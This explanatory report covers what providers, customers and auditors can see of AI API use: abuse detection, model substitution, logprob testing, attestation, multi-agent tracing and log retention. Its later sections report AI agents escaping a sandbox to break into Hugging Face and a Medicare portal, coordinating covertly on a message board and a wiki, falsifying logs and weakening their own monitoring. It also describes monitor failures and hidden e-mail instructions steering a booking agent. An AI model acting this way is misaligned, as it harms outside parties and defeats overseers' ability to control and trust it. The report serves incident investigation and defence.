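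Even a provider that can read the full text of every call often can't tell whether the user has permission for what they are doing. Suppose a hotel group hires a security firm for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into its systems. The tester asks a model to find the group's servers, look for outdated software, write a script that tests a known login flaw, and list the accounts the script got into. An intruder who wants guests' card numbers could make the same four requests.

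Unlike the intruder, the tester has a contract naming the systems and dates. Pasting the contract into the prompt would prove little, because an intruder could paste a forged one. The intruder's requests may later differ from the tester's, if the intruder starts copying guests' records in bulk, but by then the break-in has succeeded.

Anthropic's cases include intruders whose work looked much like a professional security test. GTG-50020, the group that tricked an AI vendor into handing over its keys, kept a file defining the scope of each attack. Its agents searched for weaknesses, retested what they found and added the results to a report. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it broke into and extorted.

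The provider also sees little of what happens after the model answers. Anthropic can catch influence operations at the planning stage, but it says its visibility ends once an operation goes live. It then relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. In a Malaysian case, the operators' own dashboard showed millions of views and likes, which Anthropic could not verify.

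The amount of text an operation produces does not reliably indicate its effect. One French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response. Anthropic rated this operation two on a six-level scale of reach. It gave a four to an operation run from a single account in the Central African Republic, because a radio station broadcast the content every day.

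### What a count of banned accounts measures

Providers' abuse reports are based on cases the providers detected, so they leave out much of the abuse this section describes. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers included only the banned accounts with enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

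Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

In principle, it could explain all of it. Suppose 1,000 riskier attackers and 1,000 less risky ones are active in each half of the year:

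| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier attackers caught | 200 (20%) | 500 (50%) |
| Less risky attackers caught | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Total bans | 600 | 900 |
| Riskier share of bans | 33% | 56% |

Bans rise by half and the share of riskier accounts matches Anthropic's figures, even though the amount of abuse hasn't changed. The real scores also depend partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a better classifier could raise both an account's score and the chance of catching it.

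Guru and colleagues have some evidence of a real change. In the second half, attackers asked for help more often with tasks that imply they were already inside a network, such as finding its user accounts, and less often with malware or phishing. That makes a shift towards live attacks plausible, but the evidence comes from the same selected accounts.

Selection may also affect what the attackers appear to use AI for. Attackers used about two-thirds of the accounts to seek help developing malware, but only 6.5% to seek help moving between machines inside a network. Some attackers may not need a model for that later stage, or may use a different one. Anthropic may have banned others while they were still writing the malware, before they could use Claude for the later stage.

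The number of accounts may also differ from the number of people using them. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts, while the reseller's relay that Anthropic found in its biology investigation served more than a dozen customers through a single account. A fall in bans could therefore mean less abuse, worse detection, fewer accounts per operator or a move to another provider.

Reviewing randomly chosen conversations would give a fairer estimate of how common abuse is, but it takes a very large sample. If reviewers read n random conversations and find no abuse, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. With 10,000 conversations, that limit is 0.03%, so a service with 10 million conversations a day could still have 3,000 harmful ones. The reviewers would also have read 10,000 conversations that nobody had reason to suspect, and they would still miss abuse outside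 the provider's own service.

### Checking who the user is

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and they work best against operators who need many accounts. Suppose each attempt to open an account costs $2 and the check stops 90% of fraudulent attempts. A fraudster would then need ten attempts per account on average, at a total cost of $20. The 5,000 accounts for a distillation campaign would cost $100,000 instead of $10,000, but someone who needs one account for a break-in would pay only $18 more. If the check also wrongly rejected 1% of a million honest customers, 10,000 people would have to appeal or go elsewhere.

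Passing an identity check doesn't prove who will use the account. Anthropic found that the group GTG-50020 had automated sign-ups on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later use. The group also sent victims to imitation verification pages that relayed a genuine check, then captured the verified session once the victim had proved their identity. Someone who steals an API key doesn't need to pass a check, because the owner has already done so.

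For dangerous capabilities, providers can check more than a customer's name. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme approves particular people, services and projects to use its cybersecurity models. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers must also list the network addresses their requests will come from, which makes a stolen key harder to use elsewhere. Anthropic similarly uses a verification programme for higher-risk work that both attackers and defenders do.

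But approval doesn't show that a hotel group has agreed to a particular test. OpenAI says its programme does not set the scope of the work, and it tells customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to check each of those actions against the approved scope. The security firm could have its software reject any command aimed at a server outside the contract. This would prevent accidents, but a dishonest firm could write a false scope.

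### Sharing indicators between companies

Companies can fill some gaps by sharing indicators, such as the network addresses, websites and account names that an operation used. Anthropic found the account behind a Kenyan political campaign after OpenAI reported that users it had previously acted against were active again on OpenAI's service. The Claude account was producing batches of 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Outside investigators alerted Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

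It is safer to investigate a tip than to ban the account automatically, because automatic bans would spread one company's mistakes to the others. To appeal, a wrongly banned person may have to find out which company made the original mistake. Indicators also go out of date, since an address that an attacker rented last month may now belong to someone else.

Sharing also works only if at least one company has noticed something suspicious. In the combinations that Jones and colleagues describe, the company with the capable model sees only harmless requests, and the weaker model may run on a private server, in which case there is no indicator to share. If the attacker split the harmless requests among several providers, those companies would have to compare the content of ordinary customers' requests to find the pattern, which would intrude far more on customers' privacy than sharing a list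 of banned accounts.

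## What can customers and outsiders not see when someone else hosts the model?

A customer can't see what happens between sending a request and receiving the answer. Several companies may handle the request in that time, and the customer has to trust what they say about which model ran and who read the text.

### What the customer's own logs can't explain

Suppose the travel agency's assistant cancels 40 valid bookings. The agency logs every prompt, answer and tool call, so it knows which bookings the assistant cancelled and in what order, but not why.

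The model's full reasoning, the text it writes before answering, might show that it misread a date or followed an instruction that someone had hidden in an airline's e-mail. To guard against distillation, Anthropic gives Claude's customers only a summary of this text, so the agency's investigators can't read the full version. Anthropic also returns a "thinking signature", a reference that its API uses to find the full text again in later calls. The investigators can still use the summary and the tool log. If the cancellations began just after the assistant opened a particular e-mail, they have good reason to suspect that e-mail. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards gives weaker evidence, because it will write a new explanation that may not match its original reasoning.

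Without the model's activations, the agency can't run its own probe, such as one trained to recognise hidden instructions. It can have a second model read the logs instead. Tests of the Iris probe suggest that the second model would detect whether the night's conversations contained an attack almost as well as a probe, but would do less well at finding where the attack began. If the agency needs activations, it can run an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model would probably be less capable.

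The provider's classifiers may have flagged something that night, or one traveller may have been triggering them for weeks. The agency might see a refusal or a warning, but usually not the scores behind it. Providers have a good reason to keep scores private, since a fraudster with an account could reword a request until its score fell. The agency can fill part of this gap by running its own classifier over its logs and counting refusals for each end user. Anthropic's new arrangement for eligible companies, under which its automated systems send flags to the customer, would fill more of it.

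Host telemetry would show whether an administrator had logged in to the machines or whether the machines had a fault. This information matters most after a leak. If a traveller's passport number turns up for sale, the agency can search its own servers but can't check who opened the host's records. It has to ask the host, preferably under a contract that requires the host to keep those records and hand them over.

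The agency can also plant decoys. It could send one test booking through its reseller and another directly to the provider, each with a different invented e-mail address. If mail arrives only at the address sent through the reseller, someone on that route read or leaked the request. If no mail arrives, someone may still have copied the requests, because a company that copies them to train a model has no reason to write to the addresses.

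The agency also cannot prove which model answered. Each response includes a model name, but the server sending the response fills in that field and could put any name there. A switch to a weaker model that night might explain the cancellations. If the model belonged to another company, that company may also have received the travellers' details.

### When another company's model answers

Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, of this kind of substitution, saying they secretly used Claude to answer some of their customers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified certain coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, tagged the people using those tools, and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus. Two DeepSeek customers could therefore have sent the same question on the same day and received answers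 from different companies' models.

The customers' data was passed on with their questions. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise entered internal code and working credentials from several companies into what appeared to be Kimi. An IT operator using DeepSeek exposed credentials for a Russian government database. Both had chosen Chinese companies' services, but investigators at an American company read their requests.

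Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi of saving users' conversations with its MiMo models and replaying them through Claude to produce training data. Many of the conversations came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, and they contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi passed Claude's answers to those users. The users got the model they asked for, so even a perfect test of its answers would not have revealed the copying.

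Anthropic has the requests that reached Claude, which are strong evidence of relaying if it attributed the accounts correctly. Its records don't show what Moonshot's customers saw, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that. It also says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the rerouting.

The accused companies have said little. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said US officials' distillation charges had no basis in fact or law. But the ministry was responding to the US government at least a day before Anthropic published its report, so its statement doesn't address the rerouting.

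China's internet regulator has since begun investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and questioned staff at these two. As of 22 September, it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. An investigation doesn't confirm the accusations, but the regulator, unlike a customer, can question the people who ran the systems.

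### Resellers that sell the conversations

A reseller that doesn't swap the model can still profit by selling customers' conversations, as in the SenseTime case. Anthropic says that operators of proxy services often save conversations without the users' knowledge or consent. If the travel agency used such a reseller for a year, its 4,000 daily calls would give the reseller about 1.46 million exchanges to sell.

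A zero data retention agreement wouldn't prevent this, because it binds only the companies that signed it. The provider could delete every prompt as promised while the reseller kept its own copy. If the transcripts later appeared in another model's training data, the agency would struggle to show who had sold them. Its records would identify only the first intermediary, which may have passed the requests to others.

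林 recommends asking a supplier which companies process the requests, when it switches to other models, where it stores the data and whether it uses the data for training. A dishonest reseller can lie, so the agency should also limit what it sends. Its software could replace travellers' names and booking references with codes before sending each request, then restore the originals in the answer. The reseller could still sell the conversation, but it would contain less information about the travellers.

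### Testing a hosted model from its answers

Outsiders can't inspect the machines, but they can repeat the same request and check whether the answers change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with a prompt consisting of the single letter "x". A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called logprobs. Even identical requests get slightly different logprobs, partly because the machines process each request in a batch with other people's. The method therefore compares averages:

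1. Send "x" repeatedly to the service, and request one token of output with its logprobs. Do the same at another time, or with another service. In the main tests, each group contained ten answers.
2. List every token that appears in any answer. If an answer lacks a logprob for one of them, use the lowest logprob in that answer.
3. Average each token's logprobs within each group.
4. Calculate how far apart the two sets of averages are.
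5. Pool all the answers, divide them at random into two new groups and repeat the calculation many times.

The distance in step 4 is:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|)/n

The a's are the first group's averages for the n tokens, and the b's are the second group's. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 one week, and −0.7, −1.5 and −2.6 the next. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. If only 4 of 1,000 random divisions give an S of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.004. Chance alone would rarely produce an S that large, so the service has probably changed.

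One token can be enough because most changes to a model, such as further training, alter its parameters throughout. To measure how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 variants of five open-weight models by training them slightly further, adding noise to their parameters, or removing some parameters. They compared their method with one that checks accuracy on 100 algebra questions and another that compares the text of answers.

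| | Logprobs | Algebra questions | Text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for all variants | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.670 |
| Smallest removal of parameters it reliably detected | 1 in 1,024 (the smallest tested) | 1 in 16 | 1 in 2 |
| Cost of hourly sampling for a year | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two AUCs overlap, so the advantage over algebra questions is clearer in cost than in overall accuracy. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and changes a model far less. The tested models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply exactly to the largest commercial models.

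Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at a 1% significance level would produce about 88 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 answers with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely, so this survey would have missed many of the small changes the method found in the laboratory.

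They still found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

None of this shows that a provider deceived anyone, because new graphics processors or serving software can also shift the logprobs. One of the 37 changes was probably just a superficial difference in how the service converts tokens to text. Chauvin and colleagues also had no confirmed list of changes, so they couldn't calculate how many of their alarms were correct.

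### Are two services running the same model?

A customer who suspects that a reseller is passing off a cheap model as Claude needs to compare two services, rather than one service on two dates. Gao and colleagues designed the text comparison in the table, which they call model equality testing, for this purpose. As Chauvin and colleagues describe it, the tester sends 25 prompts to both services several times and collects answers of up to 50 tokens. The test uses maximum mean discrepancy, the measure Liu and colleagues applied to queries, to check whether answers from different services are as similar as answers from the same service. Similarity depends on how many positions in two answers contain the same text.

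Text comparison can still be useful here despite its low score in the table, because the variants tested there were deliberately close to the originals. A wholly different model should be much easier to recognise. Text comparison also works with any API, whereas only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter returned logprobs. The logprob method may also be too sensitive for comparing two hosts, since it could flag a difference when the same model runs on different processors. Pasquini and colleagues instead designed questions to identify the nearest known model despite small changes to it.

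A significant difference shows that the two services behave differently on the test prompts. It doesn't show which one is running the advertised model, so the tester needs a trustworthy reference, such as the provider's own API or an open-weight model on the tester's own machine. A harmless difference in the system prompt can also change the answers.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the service may treat the tester differently from other customers. If Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek relayed only requests from users of certain coding tools, so it would not have relayed a script's "x" sent from an ordinary account. Random substitution is also hard to catch. If a host reroutes 2% of requests, 24 test requests have only a 38% chance of including a rerouted one, and a single odd answer may barely change the average. Customers can improve their chances of detecting a substitution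 by sending test prompts through the same account and software they use for real work.

A host that recognises test prompts could also use the advertised model only for those. Some services make testing more expensive, whether or not they intend to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for those sent directly to its own API.

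Testing a model's answers cannot show who else reads the traffic. If MiniMax's alleged reseller forwarded each request unchanged and returned the genuine answer, it would pass every test above even if it stored the whole conversation.

### Can the hardware prove which model ran?

Hardware attestation is meant to prove what a machine is running, so the customer doesn't have to infer it from the answers. It uses a processor with a protected region and a secret signing key from the manufacturer. When the host loads software into the region, the processor computes a hash of it. The customer's software then sends a random number, and the processor signs a statement containing that number, the hash and a public encryption key. The matching private key, needed for decryption, never leaves the region. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against a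 published one. If both checks succeed, the customer encrypts the request with the public key, so only the attested software can read it.

The random number stops the host from reusing an old statement. If the loaded software also checks a hash of the model's parameters, the customer can confirm that the model is the same as last month's. Because the encryption runs all the way to the protected region, a reseller that only forwards the traffic can't read or alter it, which is a big advantage over testing the answers.

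A valid attestation proves that the host is running software with a particular hash, but that software could still save every prompt or forward some of them to another company. Someone has to inspect the code, confirm that it matches the hash and repeat the check after each update. For a closed model, the hash shows that the host is running the file the provider named, but outsiders can't inspect that file. The proof also depends on the signing key staying secret, and the host being checked has physical access to the machine.

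Attestation also makes abuse monitoring harder. If only the protected region can read a request, the provider's monitor has to run inside that region, and any text the monitor sends to a human reviewer leaves its protection. Customers could still benefit if the provider published the rules for when text is sent to a reviewer and made those rules part of the attested software.

Mathematical proofs could reduce the need to trust the hardware, but they are still slow. Chauvin and colleagues cite zkLLM, which takes several minutes to prove a result from a model with 13 billion parameters. TOPLOC is faster but, like attestation, needs the provider's cooperation. A company that secretly reroutes its customers' requests is unlikely to offer either. For now, attestation is most useful to customers who can refuse to buy from a host that doesn't provide it.

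### What outside reviewers may see and publish

An outside reviewer may get to read evidence that customers can't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

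The finding is credible partly because Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but made no redactions. Readers can't judge the examples themselves, though. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal report, so they didn't test the monitors. The report's appendix on monitoring covers Anthropic's own use of its models. The review is therefore a reason to doubt public descriptions of monitoring in general, but it doesn't show how many fraudsters Anthropic misses among its customers.

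Outside reviewers who get more access can end up publishing less of what they saw. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

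A reviewer could test abuse monitoring in a way that lets outsiders take less on trust. With the provider's permission, the reviewer could run 200 harmful test conversations from accounts that the monitoring staff can't identify. If the monitor flagged 150 of them, its estimated recall would be 75%, give or take 6 percentage points. The figure would apply only to the kinds of abuse in the test, but the reviewer could publish it with the provider's consent and without revealing any prompts.

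## What changes when many agents make the calls?

An agent can start other agents that decide what to do next, so one request may lead to thousands of calls that no person planned. This creates far more records to search, and measures of normal use based on human habits stop working. The account a call is logged under also no longer identifies who or what decided to make it.

### One request, 8,000 calls

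Suppose an airline strike affects 200 of the travel agency's bookings, and an employee asks an agent to rebook them. This agent, the coordinator, starts 200 subagents, one for each booking, and each makes 40 calls. If each call takes 15 seconds and the subagents work in parallel, the agency makes 8,000 calls with its key in ten minutes. Someone reading one record a minute would need more than three working weeks to read them all.

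The logs are also large, because each call repeats the text of the earlier ones. If every step adds 8 KB, the logs for the whole job take up about 1.3 GB, of which only 64 MB is new text.

The agency's old volume alert fires above 5,200 calls a day. A legitimate rebooking job sets it off by raising the day's total from the usual 4,000 to 12,000. If such jobs come on one day in five and the agency recalculates its baseline, the average rises to 5,600, the standard deviation to about 3,200, and the alert threshold to about 15,300. On a day without a rebooking job, a thief could then add 11,000 calls without triggering the alert, compared with about 1,200 before.

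Switching models can also make a baseline obsolete. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying. A customer who made a similar switch could see many more failed requests even if its users wanted the same things as before.

Counting calls within each task works better. If subagents usually make about 40 calls, one that makes 400 stands out, however many others are running. A call that belongs to no known task is suspicious even if it is the only one that day. But the agency can only count this way if each record identifies the call's task.

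### What the identifiers restore

Suppose one subagent reads an e-mail containing hidden instructions and cancels a traveller's hotel. If the agency logged only the API key, it has a record of 8,000 calls that appear to come from one actor. Logging four more identifiers with each call would show how the work was divided.

| Identifier | Value in this example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| User | Employee 17 | Who made the original request |
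| Agent | Subagent 137 | Which 40 calls belong together |
| Parent | The coordinator | Who started this agent |
| Trace | One code for the whole job | Which 8,000 calls came from the same request |

An investigator can start by using the tool log to trace the hotel cancellation to subagent 137, whose calls show that the e-mail arrived just before it. The parent identifier leads to the coordinator. Both the coordinator's instructions and the employee's request mentioned only flights, so the e-mail is the likely cause. The investigator can then use the trace identifier to check whether any of the other 199 subagents read the same e-mail. Zhang and colleagues also recommend recording when one agent's output becomes another's input, because harmful instructions can spread that way.

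The software that starts the agents should assign their identifiers and give each agent its own short-lived credential that tools can check. If subagent 137 could choose its own identifier, the hidden instructions could tell it to use another agent's.

### Tracing standards and agent identity

Engineers already have standards for much of this. Trace Context, which the web standards body W3C adopted in 2020, lets programs attach a trace identifier to each web request, along with the identifier of the step that sent it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, defines common field names for agents, models and tool calls, so a company can combine records from different suppliers. In 2025 the project still labelled these definitions as in development, and by default they left prompts and responses out of the records.

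A trace identifier doesn't prove who sent a request, because any program can copy one. OAuth, a standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, offers stronger evidence. Under an extension published in 2020, a signed credential can identify the user, the program acting for them, and the earlier programs in the chain. Tools are supposed to base access decisions only on the user and the current program, and the earlier programs are listed only for information. Researchers have proposed credentials for agents that would also state what the user had authorised the agent to do.

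Outsiders can't easily tell how widely companies use these methods, because traces usually stay inside the company that makes them. But providers can't always link an agent's calls. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks whether customers' agents are following their instructions. The service can automatically stop an agent's conversation only if the customer's software uses certain features that preserve the conversation between calls. Otherwise, it can only send an alert. It doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's main APIs.

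### Joining the API, tool and network logs

API records show what a model asked a tool to do and what the customer's software reported back. They can miss most of what happens in between, because one tool call can start a program that runs for days. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that a program the agents placed on Hugging Face's servers checked for new commands every five seconds. None of these checks needed a model call.

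To find activity like this, an investigator has to join several logs. Here is how the records might look for subagent 137, which runs in a container, an isolated workspace on a server:

| Log | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| API | 02:14:07 | Subagent 137 requests tool call 9f2, to open an airline's web page |
| Tool | 02:14:08 | Tool call 9f2 runs in container 31 |
| Network | 02:14:09 | Container 31 receives 200 KB from the airline |
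| Network | 02:14:12 | Container 31 sends 40 MB to an unknown address |

The tool call's code links the first two records, and the container number and time link them to the network log. Nothing in the API or tool log explains the last record, so the agency would discover the problem only by comparing all three. The comparison requires accurate clocks and a separate container for each agent. If all 200 subagents shared one container, the network log couldn't show which of them had sent the 40 MB.

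OpenAI had a similar problem because many of its agents shared, by design, one credential for Artifactory, the internal server they installed software from. The agents found ways to reach the internet through this server, so outsiders could see the server's name but not which agent was using it. On 20 July, the two companies compared findings and connected their investigations. OpenAI had recovered Hugging Face credentials from the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. The name of OpenAI's server and an outside storage account also appeared in both investigations.

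The agents had also turned Artifactory into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. To check that their transcripts came from the right agents, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that created each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

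They also found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. Only the agents' messages revealed this chain of command. Parent identifiers would not have shown it, because the coordinator had not started the other agents.

### Thirteen agents on a schedule

Anthropic found attackers using a similar division of labour in GTG-10007, an espionage operation by Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha. A lead agent divided the work of scanning networks and exploiting systems it had entered among many subagents working in parallel. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule, collecting material such as US military contract notices and social media profiles. The group targeted about 50 organisations and stole students' personal data from an education-technology company.

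The collection agents kept working while the operators were away, so the hours of use did not show when a person was present. Several operators shared tools and infrastructure, and Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates. The automated work covered foreign governments, while the operators focused their own manual break-ins on targets in China.

The calls still contained patterns. To search for software flaws, the group had Claude make thousands of calls, often one after another, to a decompiler, which turns finished software into something closer to readable code. The group also saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. An agent can use such notes only if they appear in its prompts, so the same target list could appear in sessions that otherwise looked unrelated. A stateful monitor could search for these repeats.

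Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the group this way, or how long the operation ran before anyone noticed. The case is therefore good evidence of how much investigators can reconstruct from the records, but not of how quickly they can detect a swarm. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

### Who noticed OpenAI's agents, and when?

The dates are clearer for OpenAI's own agents, which broke rules during training and testing without an attacker directing them.

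| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Unauthorised use of a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, in September |
| Messages on a German wiki | Under way by June | The wiki's moderators, who began deleting the pages in June |

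OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When the agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July.

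OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. More logging alone would not have solved this, because people had already seen much of the evidence, but what they knew did not reach those who could have kept the tests closed.

The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An agent researching medical spending broke into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs. It e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message about 36 hours later.

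OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Better detection could have shortened only the time it took to find the breach. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It also said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

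By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 such incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Like a count of banned accounts, this list excludes undetected cases.

Outsiders had to work out whose agents were writing the messages on the German wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers found related traffic from OpenAI's web-fetching service and visits from OpenAI's network addresses. Such records can identify a company but not a particular agent or its task. Fortune (2026) adds that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had shut the agents down, which is plausible, but agents can also stop together for other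 reasons. METR saw many agents in the Hugging Face incident stop at the same time and couldn't explain why.

### Can software review the records?

No group of people could read billions of runs, so companies use models to review them. According to AI News, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents gives GPT-5.4 Thinking the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Scientific American reports that OpenAI has also added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each step separately. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told the magazine that this should be standard.

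OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning didn't run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff had let the test continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the speed of the travel agency's rebooking job, agents would make 24,000 calls in that time.

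OpenAI's monitoring for customers also runs after the event, so an agent may have completed a harmful action before the alert arrives. An alert may not include a reason, particularly for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI warns that alerts can miss problems, flag legitimate work and leave gaps in the record, so the agency would still need its own logs.

METR has published detailed figures on the cost of a thorough review. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. A routine monitor should cost less, since it doesn't need to run repeated experiments on the same records. But a single batch of tests in July involved tens of thousands of agents. At $300 each, reviewing 30,000 of them would cost $9 million.

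The review was expensive but still contained errors. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which initially missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one didn't make clear that an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

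Models that grade other agents' work can have similar problems. Forlini describes an agent that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect. In another case, on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

The records may also be incomplete or false. METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. Those records should include the time of each action. METR also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, in small and obvious experiments.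 OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. In October, OpenAI also disclosed cases in which agents had weakened their own monitoring. At least one copy of the logs should therefore be kept where the agents can't change it.

People can still check samples, as METR did with its 100 messages. A sample that size can show whether a dataset is broadly complete, but it has a 90% chance of missing something that occurs in one message in a thousand. Checking the results directly works better for rare, serious actions. The travel agency's employee can't read 8,000 calls, but can compare the 200 new bookings with the airlines' records and look for hotel cancellations that nobody requested.

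## How long are usage records kept, and who may read them?

An investigator can trace an agent's calls only while the records exist. Most providers delete ordinary prompts and responses within weeks, but they can keep text that a classifier has flagged for months or years. Under some agreements, they store almost nothing.

### The terms side by side

OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days to check for abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's standard limit is also 30 days, but according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it can keep flagged text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A score can therefore be kept for five years after the text is deleted, when nobody can check whether the flag was correct.

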